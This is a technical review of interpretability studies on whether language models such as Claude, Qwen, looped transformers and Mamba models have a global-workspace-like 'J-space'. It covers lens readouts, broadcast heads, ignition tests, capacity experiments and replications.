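| Words that stay in the top 25 of the readout, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Reports of an injected thought (54% with all heads intact) | 9% | Slightly above 54% |
| Loss of experiential language, relative to removing J-space content directly | About a third | Almost none |

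Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the broadcast heads mainly affect what the J-space holds and have little direct influence on the output. The numbers support this only weakly. Removing broadcast heads displaced about 2.4 times as many readout words as removing random heads (33 percent versus 14 percent) and changed 2.5 times as many next-token predictions. Since both effects grew by about the same factor, the readout may simply be easier to disturb than the output.

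The injected-thought result is much stronger. The researchers chose the heads from the weights alone, and removing them nearly eliminated the reports, while removing random heads left them intact. However, random heads may have smaller outputs in general, so a better control would remove heads that copy some other kind of content equally strongly.

The experiment also tests only one use of the content. A concept planted in the user's message has to reach the reply before the model can name it, and the broadcast heads are apparently an important part of that route. Removing these heads does not show how many components use the concept once it arrives. As Butlin and colleagues noted, it also leaves open whether each head copies more than part of the J-space.

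A further measurement takes the variance, across all heads in neighbouring layers, of how strongly each head's weights respond to a direction. J-space-aligned directions scored high on the weights that determine what heads copy, and lower, though still above chance, on those that determine where heads attend. This fits the idea that J-space content is mainly what attention moves around. But a high variance means that heads respond unequally. If ten heads all responded with 1, the variance would be zero, whereas if one responded with 3 and the other nine with 0, it would be 0.81. A high score therefore indicates that some heads specialise in carrying the content, and direct evidence that many parts of the network read it would need a different measure.

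### How much the lens builds in

A J-lens vector is, by definition, a direction with a consistent effect on what the model may say, so strong connections to later components are partly to be expected. Ostrow and colleagues show where this preference enters. They write the J-lens vector for a token q as a weighted sum:

v(q) = σ₁m₁(q)d₁ + σ₂m₂(q)d₂ + …

Each d is a direction in the residual stream at the layer being read, and σ is the size of its average effect on the final layer. The factor m(q) measures how well that effect matches the direction for q in the unembedding matrix. If two directions match equally well but have effects of size 10 and 1, the stronger one accounts for 100/101, or about 99 percent, of the squared length of their combined contribution. Directions that later layers amplify consistently therefore tend to dominate the J-lens vectors.

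This preference does not guarantee that many parts of the network will read a direction. The residual stream can carry a direction unchanged to the unembedding matrix, so it can affect the output without any neuron or head reading it. Ostrow and colleagues also note that the preference for amplified directions need not be strong, especially near the output, where the average Jacobian becomes closer to the identity matrix. The J-lens vectors are defined the same way in every layer, yet their gain is near 1 before the workspace layers. This suggests that the definition alone does not produce a tenfold gain, although the early-layer vectors may be too noisy for a fair comparison.

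In the search for broadcast heads, Gurnee and colleagues also used a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which had the same lengths and the same angles between them but pointed in different directions. The best heads for the rotated vectors scored much lower than those for the real ones, so the arrangement of the vectors cannot explain the result, as it might if any tightly clustered set were easy to copy. But rotation also removes the vectors' influence on the output, so this control cannot show whether the method found well-connected directions because it had selected influential ones.

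SAE features are a better control for that problem. The SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations, without regard to how they affect the model's output. The researchers use the lens only to sort the features by kurtosis, which measures how sharply peaked a feature's scores are, regardless of their scale. In the early workspace layers, the top 1 percent of features even had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues think these features may be closer to the model's actual workspace directions because they don't have to correspond to single tokens.

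The sorting may still favour influential features indirectly. A feature with no consistent effect on the output will probably have noise-like scores and therefore low kurtosis. Sorting by kurtosis alone also mixes abstract concepts with features that mainly promote the next token. A stricter control would compare features that have equally large average effects on the output but differ in how concentrated those effects are on particular words.

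This objection applies less to the connections from earlier components, because the lens measures only what happens after a given layer. Its definition doesn't require many earlier neurons to write in the direction of a J-lens vector, yet they do so more than chance predicts. However, this is evidence about how many components write the content rather than how many read it, and some of these neurons may only be helping to predict the next word.

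Nanda offers a hypothesis for why widely read directions might line up with words. Circuits that share a concept need to use the same direction for it, but it matters little which one. If training sometimes pushes the concept towards the direction for saying its name, that push will add up over many texts, while more arbitrary pushes cancel. A circuit that passes information to only one other circuit has no need for a shared direction. If so, the link between how widely a direction is read and whether it lines up with a word would be a fact about the model and not only a product of the lens. Nanda's replication on Qwen did not include MLP gain or broadcast heads, so the evidence for these measurements comes only from Gurnee and colleagues.

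### Mapping connections without the lens

Researchers can also study who reads from whom without choosing any contents in advance. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared what each component writes with what every later component reads in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. If W is the matrix through which one component writes and R the matrix through which another reads, their coupling is

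C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine similarity between the direction in which one writes and the direction in which the other reads. In a residual stream with d entries, the average of C² for randomly oriented components is 1/d. GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so a typical chance value of C is about 0.036.

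In 70 to 89 percent of attention head pairs, the overlap was far from chance. Some pairs were strongly coupled, while others overlapped less than random heads would. Heads also formed communities, one of which contained all five of the model's known induction heads. These heads continue a repeated passage by copying whatever followed the current token last time. Removing that community reduced the model's ability to copy this way by 94.7 percent.

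This supports the assumption that components in the same stream can read very different parts of it. Some pairs overlap less than chance, as one would expect if training keeps some information away from components that have no use for it. Wang then combined the couplings of all the heads to find a shared two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting it removed 82 to 96 percent of this copying ability in six models. The experiment showed that the subspace matters for one kind of task, so it is not yet evidence of content that many tasks can use.

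Wang's map, MLP gain and neuron matching show which connections the weights permit, not how much the model uses them. For example, a neuron may match the direction for France well but stay inactive whenever France appears, because other parts of the activation suppress it. The map also connects components rather than contents, so it cannot show how many components read "France". Wang suggests adding SAE features to the map as readers and writers, which would let researchers count the components connected to each feature without using the lens.

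### A gradient in connectivity

The results for the six bands of SAE features show no sharp boundary between local content, which is narrowly read, and broadcast content, which is widely read. Neuron matches became steadily more common from the least aligned band to the most aligned one, and tail energy rose in the same order.

The share of neuron matches could rise steadily from the bottom band to the top even if every feature were either widely or narrowly read, with none in between. For example, 80 percent of the features in the top band might be widely read, 60 percent in the next, and so on down.

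The tail-energy results are harder to explain this way because they are medians. If every feature scored either 10 or 1, the median of a band would be 10 when more than half of its features were widely read and 1 when fewer than half were, so the six bands would show only two values. In the workspace layers, the bands instead separated in order of their alignment. This favours a gradient over two uniform classes, although two classes that each varied a lot could produce a similar pattern.

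The gradient is uneven. The bottom half of the features had a gain near that of random directions, and a small minority had the highest values. Comparing only the two ends would show a large difference whether or not there is a gap between them. To find out if there is one, researchers would have to count how many parts of the network read each feature and check whether few features fall in between.

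## Whether entry is sudden and whether contents compete

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of connections that read a piece of content varies gradually from few to many. Entry into the workspace could still be sudden. Global workspace theory predicts that each piece of content enters abruptly and keeps others out, whether or not the workspace has a sharp boundary. Testing these predictions requires varying the model's input and measuring how its layers respond.

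### What sudden entry would look like

Suppose an experimenter slowly raises the contrast of a picture of a cup, starting from a blank screen. If processing is gradual throughout, the signal for "cup" grows steadily with the contrast. If there is ignition, early visual processing still follows the contrast, but the workspace contains almost nothing about the cup until the contrast reaches a threshold. Just above that threshold, the workspace contains a full representation of the cup.

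An average over many trials can hide whether entry is gradual or sudden. If the average response at the threshold is half the maximum, the cup might be half present on every trial, or fully present on half of the trials and absent from the rest. Only the second pattern is all-or-none, and it gives the single-trial responses a distribution with two peaks.

Limited room should also make contents compete. People counting the passes in a basketball video often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. Huang and Wang describe a 2003 simulation by Dehaene and colleagues in which competition and all-or-none entry occur together. The simulation presented two visual targets in quick succession, and the first could prevent the second from igniting. It predicted that people would see the second target either clearly or not at all. When people rated how visible the target was,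 their ratings clustered around those two outcomes.

In their commentary on the J-space, Dehaene and Naccache object that Gurnee and colleagues showed limited capacity but not all-or-nothing entry. They say content in the workspace can be strong or weak, but it should be either present or absent, depending on whether other contents already occupy the space. The experiment they call decisive would show a model images at different contrasts. As contrast increases, J-space representations should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers should rise steadily. They also want to test stimuli exactly at the threshold, to look for two peaks in the distribution of responses, and to test the model on a task that requires holding two concepts at once.

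In reply, Gurnee and colleagues added analyses of ambiguous inputs and double tasks. Dehaene and Naccache think these analyses point to a system with limited capacity, though they are unsure whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace. In their published commentary, they still write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they observe mirrors ignition in the brain.

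### Blending two countries

The added analysis blends two words instead of fading a picture. Each token enters the network as a vector called an embedding. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

If A is Japan and B is Peru, α = 0 gives pure Peru, α = 1 gives pure Japan, and values in between give a blend that matches no real word. The researchers combined 16 pairs of countries with 40 sentences and increased α from 0 to 1 in each of the 640 combinations.

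They then measured how far the activation at the blended word had moved from one country to the other. If h_A and h_B are the activations for the pure countries at the same layer and position, the position of a blended activation h along the line between them is

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B, 1 for pure A and 0.5 halfway between. It doesn't depend on the J-lens, so it can also detect changes in layers that the lens reads badly.

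In the early layers, the share rose smoothly and roughly in proportion to α. From about 38 percent of depth, where the workspace layers begin, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at a threshold. The switch was about as sharp in later layers. The lens readouts changed at a similar depth. After the first few layers, they included the country names for pure inputs but not for blends. By 38 percent, one of the two names appeared even for the most ambiguous blends.

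To check whether the distribution of shares had two peaks, the researchers examined it at the value of α where each pair was most ambiguous on average. In the early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the network, the shares for the J-space component were mostly near 0 or 1.

The two peaks add less to the evidence than they would in a brain experiment, where the outcome varies between repetitions of the same stimulus. A language model that processes the same input twice gets essentially the same activations, so the variation here comes from using different sentences. Each sentence has its own threshold, and a steep switch combined with varied thresholds produces two peaks. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6, and each share goes from 0.1 to 0.9 when α changes by only 0.02. At α = 0.5, about nine trials in ten will have a share below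 0.1 or above 0.9. The two peaks would therefore need no explanation beyond the steep switch and the varied thresholds.

The experiment also differs from the one Dehaene and Naccache proposed, in which a faint picture tests whether anything enters the workspace at all. A blend tests which of two contents wins, and one always does. Erik Hoel suggested that ignition in a language model might only mean settling on one reading of an ambiguous prompt, which describes this result fairly well. Blending a country's embedding with the average embedding of many unrelated words would be closer to fading a picture, because the country could then fail to appear.

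### Does the sharp switch mark entry to a workspace?

The transition also becomes sharp in the rest of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the 16 strongest J-lens vectors and repeated the measurements on what remained. They measured steepness by the transition's width, the change in α needed to move the share from 10 to 90 percent. The width was large in early layers for both parts of the activation and fell steeply between about 21 and 42 percent of depth. It was somewhat smaller throughout for the J-space component and reached its minimum earlier there.

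The distributions show the same order. About halfway through the network, the J-space component's distribution had two clear peaks, while the remainder was still near the midpoint in many trials. By the middle of the workspace layers, both distributions had two peaks, though the J-space component's were more distinct.

The delay is weak evidence that the model settles on a country in the J-space before the decision spreads to the rest of the activation, because the remainder could look smoother even if everything in it switches abruptly. The J-space measurement uses only the directions for the two countries, while the remainder combines many kinds of information. If ten parts of the remainder switch instantly, but at ten different values of α, their total rises in ten small steps that look like a gradual change. Researchers could test which part leads by clamping the J-space component at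 an even mixture of the two countries and checking whether the remainder still settles on one.

The steep narrowing also begins well before the workspace layers, at about 21 percent of depth, which suggests a gradual build-up over many layers. Such a build-up can produce a sharp switch without any special mechanism for entry. For example, if each layer squares the odds in favour of the stronger country, a 60 to 40 blend starts with odds of 1.5 to 1, which rise to 2.25, 5.1, 26 and then 657. The stronger country's share goes from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and more than 0.99. No single layer causes the switch, but after four layers almost any uneven blend looks like one country or the other. A 51 to 49 blend has only reached about 65 to 35 by then, so the switch is steep but not perfectly abrupt.

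Cleaning up activations like this would help a network whether or not it has a workspace. Superposition leaves faint traces of many concepts in every activation, and later layers work better if they can ignore them. The cleanup would create stable regions of activation space, where moderate changes to the input have little effect, separated by narrow borders where small changes have a large effect. Blending two countries would then produce a sharp switch wherever the path between them crossed a border. If the middle layers have stable regions for all sorts of content, the switch is weak evidence of broadcast.

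An obvious control is to blend content that the model processes routinely, such as two grammatical forms. If these switched as sharply as the countries and at the same depth, without appearing in the J-space, sharpness would be a general property of the middle layers. If they changed smoothly while the countries switched, that would be much better evidence for a boundary between the two kinds of content. The character count in the line-breaking task might change smoothly, because the model represents neighbouring counts along a continuous curve, where a mixture of two counts may resemble a count between them.

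### Steepness across layers

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, proposes a single number for how suddenly information appears in a network. In studies of the brain, the probability of ignition typically follows an S-shaped curve as the strength s of a stimulus increases:

P(ignition) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − s₀)))

Here s₀ is the threshold and β is the steepness. Rahbar keeps the shape of the curve but replaces the strength of the stimulus with the layer ℓ, and replaces the probability of ignition with the accuracy of a linear probe trained on that layer's activations:

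accuracy(ℓ) = lowest + (highest − lowest) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

The fitted β is the Ignition Index. It is high if a probe's accuracy goes from poor to good within a few layers, and low if it improves a little at every layer.

Rahbar tested 12 models with 70 million to 9.2 billion parameters, most of them from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families. In seven tasks, the probe had to detect properties such as whether a sentence was grammatical, what type of name it mainly contained, or what grammatical role its subject had. Rahbar varied the strength of the input by masking a random share of the words, at six levels from none to all.

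With the correct labels, the index averaged 113.1 across 11 of the models. When Rahbar shuffled the labels, leaving nothing real for the probes to learn, it fell to 11.8. The ordinary transformers averaged 130.0, compared with 68.7 for two Mamba models, which have no attention heads. Larger models did not consistently have a higher index than smaller ones.

These numbers measure how abruptly a probe's accuracy rises from one layer to the next, while ignition concerns how the response changes with the strength of the input. Accuracy could jump between layers and still rise smoothly with input strength at every layer, so this is not the same finding as the sharp switch in Claude, though the two seem to agree. Rahbar predicted that stronger inputs would produce a higher index, but this was not confirmed, and several models had their highest values with weak or intermediate inputs. Rahbar suggests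 that a very weak signal becomes readable in a single layer or not at all, while a strong one can build up over many layers.

The reported index values are also much too high to resolve with only one probe measurement per layer. By Rahbar's formula, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.39/β layers, so an index of 130 means a rise over about 0.03 of a layer. If the midpoint lies halfway between two layers, an index of 10 already puts almost 99 percent of the rise between them, and higher values fit the data almost equally well. In 116 of the 504 fits (23 percent), the index reached 300, the maximum Rahbar allowed. This happened mostly with heavily masked inputs, where the probes were close to guessing. Without these fits, transformers still averaged higher than Mamba models (77.2 versus 36.4), but both averages remain far too high to resolve with these measurements.

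The choice of tasks also matters, because agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "these cups", is a typical example of information that a model uses routinely. If such information becomes readable abruptly, abruptness is not unique to broadcast content. The index therefore gives little support to the idea that ignition marks entry to a workspace, and may count slightly against it. Plotting accuracy in Rahbar's data against input strength, separately for each layer, could be more useful, because it would show whether a smooth response in early layers becomes a threshold response in later ones.

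### How much fits at once

Contents would not have to compete in a workspace with unlimited room. The estimate of about 25 active J-lens vectors suggests a limit looser than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. However, several vectors may express a single idea.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. A word counted as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one of the workspace layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma. The number stayed the same as the list grew, because words dropped out soon after the model had read them. In a single layer, 79 percent of the way through the model, only one or two were present. Different layers apparently contain different words, which increases the total.

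Lists from one category gave a very different result. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Within a few words, it contained nearly all 80 members of the category, including ones the model had not yet read. This is possible because 25 places in each of about 14 layers leave room for several hundred words. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category with many related vectors rather than remembering 80 separate words.

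When the category changed, the old words disappeared quickly. After eight animals, a single colour filled most of the readout with colours. In lists of four blocks of 20 words, each category was present throughout its block and vanished within a few words of the next block. Words within a block remained long after the model had read them, so the new category removed them rather than the passage of time. Dehaene and Naccache take this as evidence that the J-space contains a small number of coherent ideas, perhaps best understood as a single "state of mind".

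Because the lens favours words that the model may say later, prediction could make one category replace another. This would look like competition for limited room even if the workspace had no such limit. In a list of animals, the most likely continuation is more animals, including ones not yet read, and after a colour it is more colours. In a random list there is little to predict, so fewer words from it should appear.

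The model also only had to read the list, which didn't require keeping the old words active, and its attention heads could look up any earlier word. Psychologists measure human memory by asking people to use or repeat what they have seen. A comparable test for a language model would require it to use several unstated items at once, for example by asking for the total number of legs on three animals that the text describes but does not name. Increasing the number of animals would show whether performance drops after a certain point, and the readouts would show whether the J-space reaches its capacity at the same point.

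### Two tasks at the same time

The double tasks come closer to this, because the instructions give the model a reason to keep both contents active. The model had to copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on two other things. In one version these were two concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals, and in the other they were citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2. Gurnee and colleagues took the tokens where one content was among the top ten in the readout and counted how often the other was too. To estimate the overlap expected if the two did not affect each other, they took the second content from a separate run in which the model had only that task.

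| The model concentrates on | Overlap when done together | Overlap expected without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts appeared at the same token nearly as often as expected, but the concept and the calculation did so less than a third as often as expected. For example, while the model copied "crookedly on the wall", fruits and animals both appeared at "ook", part of "crookedly", and neither appeared at "on". In the version with the calculation, fruits appeared at "ook" and the result at "on".

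The tasks alternated, and neither completely displaced the other. The calculated answer ranked among the top five somewhere in the response on 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when the calculation was the only extra task, and the drop was smaller for the concept. A transformer can alternate easily because each token has its own residual stream, so it can use one position for a calculation and the next for a concept. People have no equivalent set of parallel positions, which may be why even simple tasks can delay each other by hundreds of milliseconds.

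These results fit a workspace with limited room better than the word lists do. However, they do not match the human bottleneck that Dehaene and Naccache describe, in which the workspace can attend to only one representation at a time, because two concepts hardly interfered with each other. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that whether a task excludes other content may depend on its difficulty. It could also matter that each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, while a concept only has to stay active.

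Ranking could create some of the apparent competition. If "orange", "lemon", "fruit" and their variants fill most of the top ten places, a number may drop out even though its representation is as strong as ever. The two concepts shared tokens almost normally despite this limit, so it probably does not explain the whole effect. Comparing the strength of each content's J-lens vector, instead of its rank, would remove the doubt.

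The measurements also cover only what was readable, not how well the model did the calculation, because it never had to state the result. A follow-up experiment could ask the model for the answer after it copies the sentence. If the model is still correct on trials where the answer never appeared in the readout, losing a place in the J-space made little practical difference.

Huang and Wang cite related evidence from a 2026 study by Chun and colleagues, who measured how clearly a model's internal states differ with the value of an intermediate result. The differences were clear during the step that computed the value and the later step that needed it. They faded between those steps, though a trained probe could still find the value. Chun and colleagues interpret this as limited capacity going to whichever computation is in progress. On that reading, content that fades is still present and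 can become prominent again when a task needs it.

### Selecting one object in a picture

Pictures suit a test for competition because they contain several objects and a question usually concerns only one. Huang and Wang ran such a test with their pair of lenses for models that process images. They chose three visible objects in each of 100 photographs of everyday scenes. For each object, they wrote a question that identified it by its colour, position or relation to something else, without naming it. They then read the model's state just before it answered.

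A layer passed the test for a photograph only if, for each of the three questions, the name of the requested object ranked above the names of the other two. If the picture alone determined the ranking, the same object would always come first and the layer would fail. If the ranking were random, the layer would pass about one time in 27.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate was close to zero in the early layers of the part that combines image and text, and rose sharply in the layers that Huang and Wang identify as the workspace. The wording of a question can give away its answer, so they repeated the questions with a plain grey image, and the success rate rose much less. They found the same pattern in nine models, three each from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families. In the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models selected more reliably.

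The requested object is also the word the model is about to say, so its high rank could simply reflect preparation of the answer. In some individual examples, however, the prompt also changed how readable words outside the answer were. One picture had a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right. Asking about the object on the left made "cup" more readable than "book", and also made "blue" more readable, although the question did not ask for a colour. Telling the model to ignore the book and name the other object made "book" less readable than a direct question did, even though the model answered "cup" both times.

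This shows selection, but not necessarily competition for limited space. The test compares the ranks of three names, and a layer can pass with the three objects in first, second and third place. To show competition, researchers would have to keep the question the same and find that the presence of a second object makes the first less readable. For example, they could remove the book from the picture and see whether the cup becomes more readable.

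The sharp rise in success is not ignition either. Like the Ignition Index, it describes a change from layer to layer. Huang and Wang varied the question but not the contrast of the pictures, which were always fully visible. Their method could still be used for the experiment that Dehaene and Naccache asked for, since it can read the image both before and after it is combined with the question. The grey images already provide the zero point. Fading a photograph towards grey in small steps would show whether the name of an object follows the contrast in the image encoder and then switches on at a threshold in the later layers.

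Huang and Wang's evidence that selection develops late in training is weaker than their evidence that selection occurs. They trained a small network to connect an existing image encoder and language model, and tested one picture of a cup and a book at different points in training. Early on, both names became more readable, but "book" was more readable than "cup" whichever object the question asked for. Results differed clearly between the questions only after 1,000 training steps, and at later stages the name of the requested object was more readable.

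## Replications and tests on other architectures

Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens and many of its test prompts. According to *J-Space*, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia has also published ready-made lenses for dozens of open models, so outside researchers can easily repeat much of the Claude work on those models. Most use the same lens and similar prompts, though, so their results show whether the findings hold for other models, but not whether a different method would lead to the same conclusions.

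### Two replications on one Qwen model

The first replication appeared alongside the Anthropic study. Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia worked from an advance draft and used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They built the lens from 25 passages instead of 1,000 and wrote new test questions to suit a model weaker than Claude.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to report | Weak positive effect |
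| Concentrating on a concept during another task | Moderate success |
| Similarity between layers | Blocks visible but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Concepts in several languages | Reading and swapping both worked |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but related words ranked well above others |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the unspoken step worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
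| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The two failures matter because planned rhymes and arithmetic were among the Claude results that Nanda found most convincing. He thinks mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures. The small number of passages is a less likely cause, because ten were enough for Claude, and Huang and Wang could see the broad split between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B with a lens built from a single prompt.

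Nanda also has doubts about some of the experiments on Claude. When researchers suppress concepts such as "test" while the model writes a long response, they may only be stopping it from using those words, and what it has written affects what it does next. He also wonders whether English words rank high in the readouts partly because their unembedding vectors are longer, which would give them more extreme scores.

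His team's most original finding depends on Qwen's vocabulary, which includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the readouts for ambiguous sentences. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, they appeared shortly before "song" and "poem". Steering against them made the model miss more puns and rhymes. For example, it normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but in one steered response it praised the nutritional value of eggs.

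This evidence is preliminary. The researchers picked the prompts by hand, removing the tokens' directions had little effect, and steering can damage a model in general ways. But Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations, which the lens misses because no single English token expresses them. If he is right, the amount of shared content researchers find in a model depends partly on how its developers divided text into tokens.

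In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid tested the same Qwen model using 1,000 passages and eleven groups of experiments. Their results were closer to Claude's. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another produced the matching answer in 42 percent of 192 trials, compared with 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On two-step questions, the swap succeeded in 52 percent of trials. The two-step result does not answer Nanda's objection, because a swap that changed the answer without going through the unspoken step would also count as a success.

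Other findings did not replicate. Qwen never named an injected concept as its first choice in 101 trials, whereas Claude named most of them. When Qwen had to state how many characters a line held, the count ranked first in the readout on only 9 percent of trials. The original study used a looser standard, under which a number could appear anywhere near the top of the list. Still, the character count is one of the two central examples of routine information becoming available on demand, so the weak result is a real gap in the replication.

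The other central example is the language of a passage. In Qwen, the language was readable only when the task required the model to use it explicitly. In Claude, "Spanish" was about equally readable in both cases, and only a swap showed that some tasks used it and others did not. Wang and Reid's score measures readability, so it doesn't repeat that swap, and Nanda's list of experiments doesn't include it either. The best evidence that a model can use the same information in two ways therefore still comes from Claude.

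### Models that run the same layers repeatedly

Gurnee and colleagues did not know whether a transformer's many layers could serve the same function as feedback loops in the brain. Wang and Reid studied this question in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, and its training rewards good predictions at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125, with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a block of four layers (16 times in these tests), and its training rewards only the final prediction. The block also receives the encoded input again at each repetition.

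A single lens aimed at the end of the network was misleading. In Ouro, it showed punctuation throughout the first three loops, but lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful concepts from the second loop on. Given "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the first loop's readout contained "boots" and "footwear", and the second loop's contained "Italy", which remained readable in loops three and four.

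At the end of each loop, however, Ouro converts its conclusions into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop works out "Italy" again instead of carrying it forward. Swaps therefore work more often when repeated. Changing a concept in loops two, three and four redirected 38 percent of answers, compared with 21 percent when it was changed only in loop two. When a swap only in loop two failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of that loop, then fell to 44th as the later loops restored the original.

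In Huginn, content stayed readable for much longer. For "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third repetition through to the sixteenth. This resembles the sustained activity that workspace theory expects from feedback loops, but two further experiments indicate that Huginn keeps recomputing the answer and retains it for only about two repetitions without the input that produced it. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying the input after several repetitions, the median rank of the unspoken answer dropped from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and soon reached chance. When they substituted a different prompt's input, even as late as the twelfth repetition, the model always gave the new prompt's answer.

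Both models therefore have readable concepts that influence their answers, but neither stores them the way a self-sustaining workspace would. Ouro also shows why a harmless removal is weak evidence that a computation is routine. Removing one concept's direction in loop two left every previously correct answer correct, because later loops rebuilt the concept. Removing ten directions in the same loop left only 6 of 42 answers correct.

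Wang and Reid also tested whether the models could report injected concepts. Ouro named the injected concept as its first choice in 31 percent of trials, while Huginn never did. Wang and Reid suggest that this ability depends on training a model to make predictions at the end of every loop. Claude's success and their own later results on models without loops make this doubtful as a general rule.

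The lens measures effects on later tokens as well as the next one, so Wang and Reid go too far when they conclude that it cannot detect content that isn't influencing the next token. They drew this conclusion after asking Qwen, Ouro and Huginn to bring to mind an unnamed member of a category, which did not make that member readable with the lens. But in their test of concentration, Qwen's readouts contained the relevant concept 38 percent of the time when the model was told to focus on it, compared with 7 percent in the control condition.

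### Mamba models and their recurrent state

Mamba models differ more from ordinary transformers because they have no attention heads to look up earlier tokens. Each layer instead keeps a recurrent state, a set of numbers that it updates at every token:

state(t) = A(t) × state(t − 1) + B(t) × input(t)

A controls how much of the old state remains, and B controls how much of the new input enters the state. If A were always 0.9, an input of 1 would shrink to about 0.35 after ten more tokens. Mamba computes these factors from the text, so it can keep some information and let the rest fade. The layer reads from the updated state and adds the result to the residual stream. A Mamba model is therefore more like a person in a trace-conditioning experiment, who has to remember the tone after it stops.

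In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid built one lens for the residual stream and another for the state. They scored each lens from 0 to 1 by how close to the top it ranked unspoken concepts that they knew in advance. For Mamba-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, the state lens did better on all six sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Residual stream | State | Both combined |
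|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Concepts in several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Associations | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Rhymes | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

Scrambling the order of the state's entries reduced the combined score for two-step facts to 0.431, below the score for the residual stream alone. The improvement therefore comes from what the state contains, not merely from having more numbers to read.

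One example shows how readouts from the state and the residual stream can complement each other. The prompt mentions the US state where the Space Needle is located, then asks Mamba-2 what lies across its northern border. "Seattle" stayed at the top of one layer's state readout from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned at the last token. This pattern did not hold for a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald. "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end and never reached the state's top 100, yet the model gave the correct month number.

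This gap in the residual stream is a problem for any account that equates broadcast content with the contents of the residual stream at one moment. The model may hold a concept in a layer's own state, which no other layer can read, and pass it on when a task requires it. Such content is available but not currently broadcast, much like information a person would become conscious of if they attended to it.

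The evidence that Mamba models use these concepts is weaker than the evidence that the lens can read them. Exchanging concepts in the residual stream and the state together produced the requested answer on only 6 or 7 of 90 two-step questions. Wang and Reid then tried a stronger method that always pushes the activation towards the new concept. The new concept entered Mamba-2's five most likely outputs on 333 of 335 trials, up from 114 with an exchange. On two-step questions, however, the models often just said the new concept. For example, after a change from Einstein to Newton, the correct answer to a question about the scientist's first name is "Isaac", not "Newton".

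A direction can be very good at making a model say a word without making the concept available to other operations, so passing a test of report doesn't show that the concept is broadly available. The results also depended on where the researchers intervened. In Mamba-3, pushing only the state produced the requested answer on 16 of 90 two-step questions, but pushing the state and the residual stream together never did.

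Tests with injected concepts also gave uneven results. Mamba-3 named 49 of 101 concepts added to its state, and Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention, named 93 of 99. Mamba-2 named four, and Mamba-1 named none. None of these models runs its layers in loops, so reporting an injected concept cannot require the training that Wang and Reid credited for Ouro's success.

### Model size and competence

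Anthropic's comparison suggests that larger models rely more consistently on readable steps, but only up to a point. Two-step swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways besides size.

Results from smaller models are much lower, but many of these models cannot answer the questions in the first place. The table combines Wang and Reid's two studies. The swap methods differed somewhat between the first three models and the last five, so small gaps between the two groups' results mean little.

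| Model | Two-step questions correct without a swap | Two-step swaps that worked | Swaps across four kinds of question that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48% | 29% | 38% |
| Huginn-0125 | 28% | 6% | 13% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 21% | 6% | 7% |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 22% | 7% | 16% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 28% | 8% | 6% |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 30% | 7% | 12% |
| Nemotron-3.5 (30B, 3B active) | 54% | 17% | 15% |

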